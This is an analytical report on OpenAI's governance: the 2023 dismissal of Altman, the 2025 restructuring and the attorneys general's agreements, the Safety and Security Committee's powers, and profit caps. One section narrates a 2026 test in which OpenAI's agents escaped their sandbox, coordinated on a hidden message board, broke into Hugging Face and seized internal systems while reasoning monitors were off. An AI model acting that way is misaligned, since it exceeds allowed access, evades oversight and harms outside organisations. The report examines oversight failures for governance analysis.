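Campbell's explanation complicates the argument in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* that employees' shares defeated the board. Money alone doesn't easily explain why Sutskever changed sides either. He had voted for the dismissal even though it put his vested shares at risk, which were worth about $4 billion at the time according to *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026). He denied worrying about their value afterwards. At the trial he said he had changed sides because he felt that otherwise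 "the company would be destroyed" (Calcalist, *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*). These two cases don't explain why the other 745 people signed, and the coming share sale surely mattered to many of them. But Campbell's signature shows that the threat to leave could win over even people whose main worry was safety.

### Could the board have won?

Some of the damage came from the way the directors acted. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. It also found that the old board had not expected to destabilise the company. Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed and attributed this to the directors' inexperience. He had not expected employees to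 feel strongly either way.

A more careful board would have secured Murati's support before naming her interim CEO. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, so she might have been able to explain the decision to staff, but she publicly supported his return. The directors could also have given employees specific examples of what Altman had done and asked Microsoft in advance how it would respond.

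Each of these steps would have made Altman more likely to find out. Sutskever had kept the memo secret for that reason, and Altman rallied support after his dismissal, which suggests that he could have done the same before it. A board in this position has to choose between moving quickly with little support and building support while the chief executive still runs the company. Better preparation would have improved the directors' chances, but they would still have depended on the staff and on Microsoft.

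### Did nonprofit control fail?

Many critics think the nonprofit board lost the fight of November 2023. The consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen asked California's attorney general to investigate whether the for-profit business now effectively controlled the nonprofit that was supposed to govern it. In 2025, its co-president, Robert Weissman, still called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

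The change of directors is better evidence for this view than Altman's return. A board can reasonably change its mind about a chief executive, particularly after a hasty decision, but its oversight is much harder to call independent when an executive it dismissed helps decide who will oversee him. At the trial, Musk's lawyer pressed Altman about his conditions for returning, which the lawyer said had included the old board's departure and Nadella's approval of the new one. Campbell testified that she had been concerned because the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety.

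The new board was not necessarily under Altman's control. D'Angelo had voted to dismiss him, and Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers. The nonprofit also kept all its legal powers. But any later director who thought of using them against Altman would know that the last attempt had failed and that three of the four directors behind it had lost their seats.

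A different reading is that the crisis showed little about whether a nonprofit board could stop a dangerous model, because the directors were not trying to stop one. The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. It concluded that the board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

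The review warrants caution. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, had joined the board as part of the agreement that brought Altman back. OpenAI published only a summary, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted. On the same day, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat. But WilmerHale also found that the old board's public statement had accurately described its reasons, so the summary did not simply vindicate Altman.

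The testimony since then largely supports the finding about trust. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner described no single cause, but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. None of the directors has said that they dismissed Altman to hold back a particular model. November 2023 therefore does not prove that employees will revolt against a safety halt. They might accept a delay of a few months if the board showed them alarming test results and left their chief executive in place.

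Trust and safety are harder to separate than the summary suggests, though. Directors who cannot trust what their chief executive tells them may not know when a halt is necessary. If he ignored an order to halt, they would have to threaten to dismiss him. The 2023 crisis did not test the board's authority to order a halt, but it did test its power to dismiss the chief executive, and that power failed.

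A more favourable reading is that OpenAI's structure allowed three outside directors and a worried scientist to dismiss Altman over the objections of people with billions of dollars at stake. OpenAI was growing quickly, its investors were about to value it at $86 billion, and the board had no financial complaint against him. Few boards would dismiss a chief executive in those circumstances. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, told the jury that choosing and judging the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important duties, and that the board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission.

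The legal protection against investors worked to the extent that they could not vote the directors out, and the directors held firm through a weekend of intense pressure. The dismissal also kept Altman off the board for more than three months and led OpenAI to tighten its conflict-of-interest rules and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. These are modest results for a board that had set out to replace the company's leader, and three of its members lost their seats.

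Any future board would depend on staff in the same way, but the staff would be different. In 2024 OpenAI decided to dissolve Campbell's team, which had studied the risks of AGI, and a second team that worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. It let their members look for other roles in the company, but Campbell found none that would let her continue the work she wanted to do, and she left, as did about half of her team. Those who left were among the employees most likely to have stayed if a board had halted a model on safety grounds.

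## What did OpenAI's 2025 restructuring remove, and what did the attorneys general keep?

After the crisis of November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit still had full legal control of the business. In December 2024 the company announced a plan to end that control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware intervened, and the restructuring that closed in October 2025 left the nonprofit with less power than before but much more than OpenAI had first proposed. The nonprofit still chooses the company's directors and can intervene on safety, but it no longer runs the business.

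### The plan to end nonprofit control

Altman had told staff in September 2024 that OpenAI would become a more traditional for-profit company the following year, according to Fortune (2024). Under the December plan, the business would become a Delaware public benefit corporation and control its own operations. The nonprofit would own some of the shares and spend its money on health care, education and science.

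OpenAI restructured mainly because it needed capital. ITPro's *OpenAI is shifting to a for-profit corporate structure* quotes the company's argument that a PBC could raise money "with conventional terms". OpenAI (2024) also listed making the nonprofit financially sustainable as one of the plan's three objectives. The nonprofit had little money of its own, starting 2025 with about $14 million, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

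Critics thought the nonprofit's control over the company mattered more than its funding. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, feared that a well-funded nonprofit on the side would leave the PBC free to become a "normal company", as The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reported. He wanted the original mission to guide product decisions, such as pricing and safety measures.

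The nonprofit also seemed likely to get a poor price. Press reports in January 2025 put its proposed stake at about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain estimated that this would give the nonprofit between 9% and 19% of the company, based on OpenAI's latest valuation of $157 billion and the $340 billion valuation it was reportedly seeking.

### Why OpenAI changed course

Elon Musk asked a federal court to block the conversion. The judge refused in March 2025 but offered to bring forward a trial of his claims. In April, Not For Private Gain sent its open letter to the two attorneys general. One of the campaign's leaders, Page Hedley, had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018.

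On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*). Altman credited civic leaders and discussions with the attorneys general (Broadband Breakfast, 2025, *OpenAI Reverses Course, Says Its Nonprofit Will Continue to Control Business*). TechSpot reported that he denied Musk's lawsuit played any part in the decision.

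Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, gave much the same explanation. In *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Delaware Department of Justice said that OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" from her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. OpenAI may have had another motive, since a friendly nonprofit that controls the board can protect managers as well as the mission. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk.

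Jennings and Bonta had unusual leverage because a charity controlled OpenAI's business. Under California law, the attorney general is the main supervisor of charitable assets in the state, even when the charity is incorporated elsewhere. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which the Delaware Department of Justice described in OpenAI's case as "all of humanity". Control of OpenAI was a valuable asset, and either official could have gone to court if the nonprofit gave it up improperly or for too little money. OpenAI might have won, but few investors would have wanted to commit billions of dollars while a court decided who controlled the company.

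Jennings had opened her review in October 2024, before OpenAI publicly confirmed its plan. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. After OpenAI's reversal in May, the two offices spent another five months negotiating the details. Bonta's office signed an agreement with the nonprofit dated 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced similar commitments the next day. In return, neither attorney general would object to the restructuring, which OpenAI completed at once.

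### What the nonprofit gave up

Not For Private Gain compared the old structure with OpenAI's first plan and the final result. The main differences were:

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit's power | Managed the business | Votes of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
| Mission comes before profit | In all decisions | In none | In safety and security decisions |
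| Authority over AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No special authority |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly about $30 billion in shares | 26% of shares, and a right to more if the price rises enough |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Of the whole business, through the nonprofit | Of the nonprofit's charitable work only | Of how the nonprofit uses its powers, and of OpenAI's new commitments |

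The nonprofit's biggest loss was its authority over ordinary business decisions. Before the restructuring, it could reject a partnership, a pricing plan or a lobbying campaign for conflicting with the mission. OpenAI Group's directors now make those decisions, and they may weigh the mission against profit, as the directors of any public benefit corporation do.

The nonprofit also lost its authority over AGI. Its board used to decide when OpenAI had built AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not include AGI. The board could therefore have chosen not to sell such a system if that seemed best for humanity. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that, under the new terms, an independent panel must confirm any announcement that OpenAI has reached AGI, and Microsoft keeps some commercial rights to OpenAI's products until 2032 even if AGI is reached sooner. The nonprofit can still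 hold back a system on safety grounds, but doing so for other reasons, such as a fear that AGI would concentrate wealth or power, would be much harder.

In exchange, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion at closing. Microsoft held 27%, worth about $135 billion, and employees and other investors owned the rest. OpenAI then raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain estimated that if all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to about 22.3% but rose in value to about $190 billion. On the same assumption, Microsoft would own about 23%, worth $197 billion, unless it bought some of the new shares.

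The foundation will receive additional shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would be better for the public. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the foundation would receive, so outsiders cannot tell how strong that incentive is or whether the nonprofit got a fair price for what it gave up.

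### What the agreements require

Not For Private Gain counts 20 commitments in the restructuring agreements, and in September 2026 it compared each with the public record. It judged OpenAI compliant with five and potentially in breach of three. It presumed compliance with eight others, mostly because there was little public evidence either way. Of the remaining four, it judged one partly met and one unclear, and two were not yet due.

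Only the foundation can appoint OpenAI Group's directors. Either the foundation or a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove them, but shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Because the foundation holds 26% of the shares, removing a director it supported would take about nine-tenths of the other shareholders' votes, and the foundation would then choose the replacement.

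The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also lists decisions that need the foundation's written approval, including changing the company's mission, selling major assets, weakening the foundation's special shares and, with some exceptions, creating new shares with voting rights in director elections. The old nonprofit needed no such list because it managed the business itself. The foundation still had these powers in September 2026, though Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that they would remain after a stock market listing.

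OpenAI Group must have the same mission as the foundation, which the first plan had not promised. The commitment refers to the wording in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI has left unchanged. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed the mission statement on its tax forms six times in nine filings and finally removed every reference to safety. A description on a tax form does not alter a charity's legal purpose, and Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI compliant on this point. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, nonetheless treats the change to the tax forms as removing safety from the mission itself.

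The campaign considers another rule the most important concession. OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The campaign had objected that replacement directors would be as free as their predecessors to choose profit, and the rule removes that freedom for safety decisions. If testers warn that a model is dangerous, directors can no longer lawfully release it to avoid the cost of a delay.

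The rule's scope is unclear, however, because OpenAI has not said publicly what it counts as a safety or security issue. Not For Private Gain rates the company as potentially in breach, mainly because of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The break-in is indirect evidence, because it shows that OpenAI's precautions failed but not whether its directors had put profit first.

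The foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new company mission or a significant loss of its special rights. The notice does not count until it contains all the material facts. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can hire experts at the foundation's expense to study the proposal, but he cannot veto it and would have to persuade a court to stop it. Members of the foundation's board must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior company executives must be available every quarter. Neither side has published anything about these meetings.

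### Staff, directors and the missing report

OpenAI Group must give the foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. This is a strong right on paper, because the company cannot withhold information or help from its overseer just by calling a request excessive. But the contract that sets out the details is private, and there is no public evidence that the foundation has used this right to hire anyone to oversee the company.

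The foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and as of September it had no chief executive. Its known hires mostly work on grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Taylor was answering a question about safety research, which the foundation does not need to do itself. Still, Not For Private Gain found it worrying that he did not mention the foundation's duty to oversee the company's safety work.

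Most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent of the company. Altman is the only director who works there, so OpenAI meets the requirement if independence only means not working for the company. But the board decides whether a director's other interests matter. Not For Private Gain found that six of the foundation's ten directors in September, including Altman, had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor, for example, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run the financial companies Nubank and BNY, both OpenAI customers.

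The agreements also gave the foundation a year to add a second director who, like the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, does not sit on the company's board. OpenAI met this deadline about seven weeks early by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026.

OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress toward its mission at least once a year. This is much stricter than Delaware's reporting rule for PBCs. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, so the first report was due in late October 2026 if the year began then. The agreement doesn't give an exact deadline, which might allow OpenAI to argue that the report was due at the end of 2026. The company had published no report by early September, and there was still no public sign of one in early December.

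The foundation's tax filing became public in December, but it mainly covers finances. It listed $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025, which Slashdot noted makes the foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets. The foundation gave away about $41 million that year. In March 2026, OpenAI said it expected the foundation to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, less than 1% of its stake's value. The missing report matters more for oversight because it could show how the foundation has used its powers over the company.

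### Musk v. Altman

Musk accused OpenAI of betraying the charitable mission he had helped to fund. His case was an unusual test of outside enforcement, because he had the money and the motive for a long lawsuit. But the court refused to block the restructuring while the case continued, so OpenAI completed it about six months before the trial began in spring 2026.

The trial did not restore the old structure. In September 2026, the foundation still held the same special shares, and OpenAI Group had not amended its certificate of incorporation.

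The case had more effect as a source of information. It produced the accounts of Altman's dismissal in 2023, sworn testimony about how the foundation works, and documents about directors' finances. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the agreement with California. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo owned shares in Cerebras. Altman also had more than $2 billion invested in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI.

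These investments show why it matters who judges a director's independence, though they do not prove that the Cerebras contract was a bad deal for OpenAI or its mission. The restructuring agreements let OpenAI Group's own board decide whether a director is independent. The public learned much of this from a competitor's lawsuit.

### The attorneys general as enforcers

Bonta and Jennings had the most influence before the restructuring closed, when OpenAI wanted their assurance that they would not object. Since then, they have had to show that OpenAI broke a commitment or that the foundation's directors failed in their duties in order to act. For instance, they could act if the foundation kept a company director who was undermining the mission.

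The California agreement gives Bonta a firm basis for a lawsuit. It lasts until both sides agree in writing to end it, and either can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring on condition that OpenAI had withheld no important facts, and he kept all his other legal rights. But the agreement sets no fines for breaking a promise and gives former employees, campaigners and the public no right to enforce it.

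An attorney general has interests besides the charity's mission. The agreement opens with praise for the jobs and economic growth that OpenAI brings to California, and its first commitment is to keep both headquarters there. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) presents this as one of the concessions he secured, along with the protection of charitable assets and the priority given to safety. Keeping OpenAI in the state makes it easier to supervise, but it would also make a governor or attorney general reluctant to drive the company away.

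Bonta nevertheless sued the foundation and the company in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper supervision, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

The complaint relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which also apply to ordinary businesses. Bonta could therefore have brought much the same case against a company with no nonprofit and no special mission. He may have chosen these laws because they did not require him to prove that the foundation's directors had breached their duties. Whatever his reason, the suit is better evidence that the state will punish unsafe conduct than that it will enforce the restructuring agreements.

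A coalition of 42 state attorneys general has been investigating user safety, data practices and child protection at OpenAI since June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). These are matters of general consumer protection, and most of the states involved had no part in the 2025 agreements.

### A major loss or a better deal?

OpenAI says the nonprofit kept control and gained the money to do much more good. When the restructuring closed, Taylor said the nonprofit had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The foundation, which had $14 million at the start of the year, has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society from the risks of AI.

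Public Citizen's Robert Weissman compared the foundation to a corporate charity that serves the interests of the business. Members of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that had campaigned over the restructuring, also thought the deal failed to protect the mission. One member, Catherine Bracy of the advocacy group TechEquity, argued in a 2026 statement published by the Economic Security Project that OpenAI's commercial aims directly conflict with the commitments it made to Bonta.

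Not For Private Gain has called the restructuring a "major loss for the public" but also a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, which would have left the nonprofit as a wealthy minority shareholder with no special role in safety. Both judgements are reasonable, because the loss is relative to the old structure, which put the mission first in everything the company did.

The old structure's advantage was smaller in practice than on paper. Its board had almost unlimited authority over OpenAI but could not sustain its dismissal of one executive for a week. Narrower powers might work better if the foundation had its own staff and the attorneys general were ready to defend it. Directors who hold back a dangerous model can now cite a rule that forbids them to consider profit, which gives them a stronger answer to angry investors.

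But many safety decisions that OpenAI's directors face are also business decisions, such as how quickly to train the next model, how much computing power to give safety researchers and whether to accept a contract that depends on an early release. The mission still governs much of what OpenAI does if these count as safety and security issues. But if the phrase covers only the final checks before release, the directors can weigh profit in most of the choices that determine how dangerous a model will be.

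## Can OpenAI's safety committee stop a model in practice?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop the company from releasing a model, and its chair has testified that it has delayed some releases. There is no public example of it holding firm against leaders who were determined to launch. It played no known part in the decisions that let OpenAI's AI agents break into Hugging Face in July 2026.

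### What the committee may do

OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024, six months after Altman's return, to advise the full board on safety. According to OpenAI (2024), Bret Taylor chaired it and Altman was one of its first four members. The board set out the committee's present authority in a resolution of 15 September 2024. Altman no longer sits on the committee, and its chair is now Zico Kolter, who headed Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department when he joined the board.

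The restructuring agreements made this internal arrangement a commitment to two states. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, the committee belongs to the foundation and oversees safety and security practices in "model development and deployment". It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when a model has met the company's own risk thresholds. Like the company's directors, its members may consider only the mission in these decisions. Anthropic's Trust has no direct power to require safeguards or halt a release.

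OpenAI's agreement with California also required the foundation and the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI had to send the contract to Attorney General Rob Bonta's office but has not published it. If the company ignored the committee, the foundation could presumably sue for breach of contract or replace the company's directors. Bonta could also ask a court to enforce the agreement.

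### How a model reaches release

OpenAI uses a policy called the Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The company tests the model for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, then judges whether the model has crossed one of the framework's thresholds and whether the safeguards are strong enough. The group makes a recommendation, and Altman or someone he designates decides, as Stokel-Walker explained. The safety committee can let that decision stand, ask for more information, require further safeguards or stop the release.

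Everyone who handles the model before it reaches the committee works for the company. The committee does not answer to Altman, but it depends on his staff to provide the test results and explain them.

It is unclear whether OpenAI must wait for the committee's answer before releasing a model. An approval right normally means that nothing happens until the holder agrees, so a busy or divided committee would hold a model back just by not deciding. A right to object is much weaker protection, because the release goes ahead unless the members spot a problem and object in time. The framework, which OpenAI last updated in April 2025, before the restructuring, does not settle the matter. *Not For Private Gain* found that the framework leaves out the committee's power to stop a deployment.

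### What counts as safety and security?

The committee's approval right covers only "safety and security", the same undefined phrase that limits the directors' duty to put the mission first. The California agreement describes the right as consistent with the committee's practice before the restructuring, but outsiders do not know what that practice was.

A model that helps people make biological weapons is plainly a safety matter, but other decisions are harder to classify. OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon in February 2026, and the Not For Private Gain campaign has asked whether the committee reviewed it. The campaign also cited a rumour that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more capable and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. If the rumour is true, a choice about cost and performance also affected how easily staff could catch the model misbehaving. A committee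 that saw only the finished model could still block its release, but by then OpenAI would have spent heavily on the design.

It is also unclear whether the committee can stop training or internal testing. The strongest measure either attorney general named is halting a release, and neither state's published terms explicitly allow the committee to stop a training run or a test. But because the committee also oversees development, it could argue that its approval right extends to work inside the company.

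Outside rules do not fill this gap. In May 2026 OpenAI published a narrower policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with AI rules in California and Europe. California can fine OpenAI up to $1 million each time it breaches the policy, but the policy mostly covers models that outsiders use, while the Preparedness Framework does apply to models that OpenAI uses internally.

### The delays so far

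In testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026, quoted by Not For Private Gain, Kolter said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also asked many other times for information or data before its final review, and that these requests had delayed models too. According to Kolter, the company had not pushed back.

Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee's authority works. The committee reviews models before launch and has made the company wait. In 2022, by contrast, Helen Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, although she was a director at the time. Informal delays, such as those caused by requests for data, may matter as much as formal ones. The committee can request data without anyone having to admit that a model is dangerous, and a company that wants to launch has a strong incentive to answer quickly.

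But Kolter was describing his own committee, and the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why. The absence of pushback is hard to interpret, because the committee may have asked only for delays that would do the company little harm, such as waiting a week for a test to finish. Kolter spoke of requesting delays and gave no example of the committee ordering a halt that management opposed.

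### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Its test, ExploitGym, requires AI agents (models that use software tools with little human direction) to find and exploit flaws in computer programs. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agents off the internet. It ran the models without some of the safeguards in its public products to measure what they could do.

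About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face to look for solutions to the test. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The dates below come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What staff knew or decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 May | Left the first note on an improvised message board during training | No known reaction |
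| 26 May | Reached the internet through a flaw in an internal software service | At about this time, one team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26 and 27 June | Gained administrator access to the service | An alert led responders to the hacking test. On-call staff advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff found the intrusion, rebuilt the service and resumed hacking tests |
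| 8 to 13 July | Got back onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Staff did not detect the attack |
| 16 and 17 July | Had turned to OpenAI's own networks | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to check on its own data |
| 19 and 20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | An alert led staff to stop the test. They connected their agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |

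OpenAI told the public on 21 July, and four days later it stopped all training and use of the prototype.

OpenAI had two good opportunities to prevent the attack. On 27 June responders knew that agents were using the software service as a message board, and they could have stopped the test. On 5 July the service's failure led to a second investigation, but its leaders did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They closed the security holes they had found, and hacking tests restarted two days later. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepted that it should have responded faster to some early signals.

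OpenAI also had automated monitors that read the reasoning models write out as they work, but it had not switched them on for these tests. They would probably have worked. The company later found that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

It is unknown whether the committee had any part in these decisions. Not For Private Gain could not tell whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. The leaders of the July response did not know about the message board, so the committee probably did not either. Its documented role begins after the attack, when an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". In its technical report, OpenAI describes teams reporting regularly to executive leadership during the response.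 Near the end, the report mentions the committee as a source of independent oversight but does not describe anything the committee did.

It would be unfair to blame the committee for the advice of 27 June. Part-time directors cannot decide at short notice whether to stop one test among many, and OpenAI would not have needed a release decision from them for a research prototype. But because the committee oversees safety practices in development, it could have set conditions in advance, such as asking OpenAI to monitor every hacking test or to stop any test in which agents got out of the sandbox.

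OpenAI has since adopted rules of this kind. It now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with software tools. It also expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These rules required no new discovery about AI, and a well-informed committee might have had them adopted before the attack.

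According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI also paused training for two weeks on models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August. Separately, OpenAI had determined that Astra models might have a "critical" level of hacking ability. The Preparedness Framework had no specific safeguards for that level, so the company devised them while developing the model.

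The committee's power to go beyond the company's thresholds is most valuable now, while the company has not yet settled its own standard. OpenAI presented the pauses as company decisions, and it is unclear whether the committee asked for them or approved the restart. The pauses are evidence that management will sometimes slow down for safety, but not that the committee could force it to.

### California's lawsuit

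California Attorney General Bonta's office announced an investigation in September 2026, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped, although it had assured the public that it kept such tests under strict control.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, it matters a great deal how many of these incidents the committee had heard about, because a part-time director might see a single incident as bad luck, but dozens would be a strong reason to restrict testing.

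The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says that an internal alert on 19 July started its investigation, and that it then contacted Hugging Face. On either account, the company took about a week to realise that its own agents were responsible.

Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. Those fines would be small for a company of OpenAI's size unless the court counts a huge number of violations, so the changes to its practices matter more. A judge could impose safeguards that the committee may already have had the authority to require.

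OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also quotes him as saying that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem. The company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a system for identifying agents that depart from its instructions.

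Pusateri has a point about the rest of the industry. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing, though Not For Private Gain describes OpenAI's incident as arguably the most serious. But the comparison suggests that the committee had not made OpenAI's internal testing noticeably safer than its rivals'.

### Part-time members and shared directors

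Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and worked on AI safety for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation argued that people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions" would strengthen its governance, and described Christiano as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate.

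According to the foundation's announcement, Christiano is a director of the foundation and attends the company's board as an observer without a vote. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported less precisely that he was joining both boards. Like Kolter, he is not a company director and so has no director's duty to balance the mission against shareholders' returns. Both are also AI researchers who can examine technical evidence themselves instead of relying on a manager's summary.

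Neither works full-time for the committee. The foundation announced that Christiano was still a senior adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he would stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of models. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff, although the foundation's board could demand staff under the restructuring agreements.

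Staff would also make up for a weakness in the committee's right to information. Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and receives its regular information, plus anything else it gets about safety and security. He should therefore know as much as the company's directors, but that does not help if nobody tells them about a problem. The warnings in May and June do not seem to have reached even the leaders of the July response. Engineers working for the committee could look at alerts and test records directly.

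The two boards also still overlap heavily, with nine of the foundation's eleven directors also on the company's board after Christiano's appointment. According to OpenAI, the committee's members when Kolter joined in 2024 included Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. All three now sit on both boards, and if they are still on the committee, they outnumber Kolter and Christiano.

Shared directors know the business well, and they must consider only the mission in safety decisions, even when acting on the company's board. The agreements also require them to train yearly in their duties to each organisation. But Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for people in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

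The overlap between the foundation's and the company's boards would matter most if the committee ordered a halt and the company refused. The foundation's strongest response would be to remove the company's directors, but nine of the eleven people voting, including Altman, would be deciding whether to remove themselves or their colleagues.

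## Can a limit on profit protect the mission?

A limit on profit reduces what people stand to gain from a risky release, while a safety committee restrains them but leaves that gain in place. OpenAI had such a limit from 2019 until October 2025, when it switched to ordinary shares. Compared with those shares, the limit would probably have brought the public far more money if OpenAI became an extreme success, and far less if it did only moderately well. There is little evidence that the limit made anyone more careful.

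### Incentives and distribution

One argument for a limit is that it weakens investors' incentive to gamble. Investors in an AI company can lose only the money they put in, however much harm a failed gamble does to everyone else, so they may favour gambles that are bad for the public. A limit reduces what they can gain from the biggest successes.

Suppose an investor's stake will be worth $600 million if the company proceeds carefully. If the company rushes, there is a 10% chance that the stake will be worth $10 billion and a 90% chance that it will be worth nothing. Rushing is worth $1 billion on average, so an investor who cares only about average returns wants to rush. With a ceiling of $1 billion on the stake's value, rushing is worth only $100 million on average, so the same investor wants the company to proceed carefully.

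The other argument, made by Altman, is that no one group of investors should own the vast wealth AGI might create.

Either argument can hold without the other. If everything above the ceiling went to the chief executive, investors would have just as little reason to gamble, but the public would get nothing. If investors had no ceiling but gave most of their gains to charity, the public might receive a lot of money, but a successful gamble would still pay investors more.

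A cap also gives whoever receives the excess a reason to want extreme profits. Under OpenAI's cap, any excess went to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In the example above, the nonprofit would collect $9 billion if the gamble succeeded and nothing if the company was careful. This incentive is less worrying than it would be for an investor, because the nonprofit's directors could not keep the money and had a duty to the mission. But Not For Private Gain objects that the foundation's new right to extra shares rewards speed, and that objection applies to the old cap too.

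### How OpenAI's cap worked

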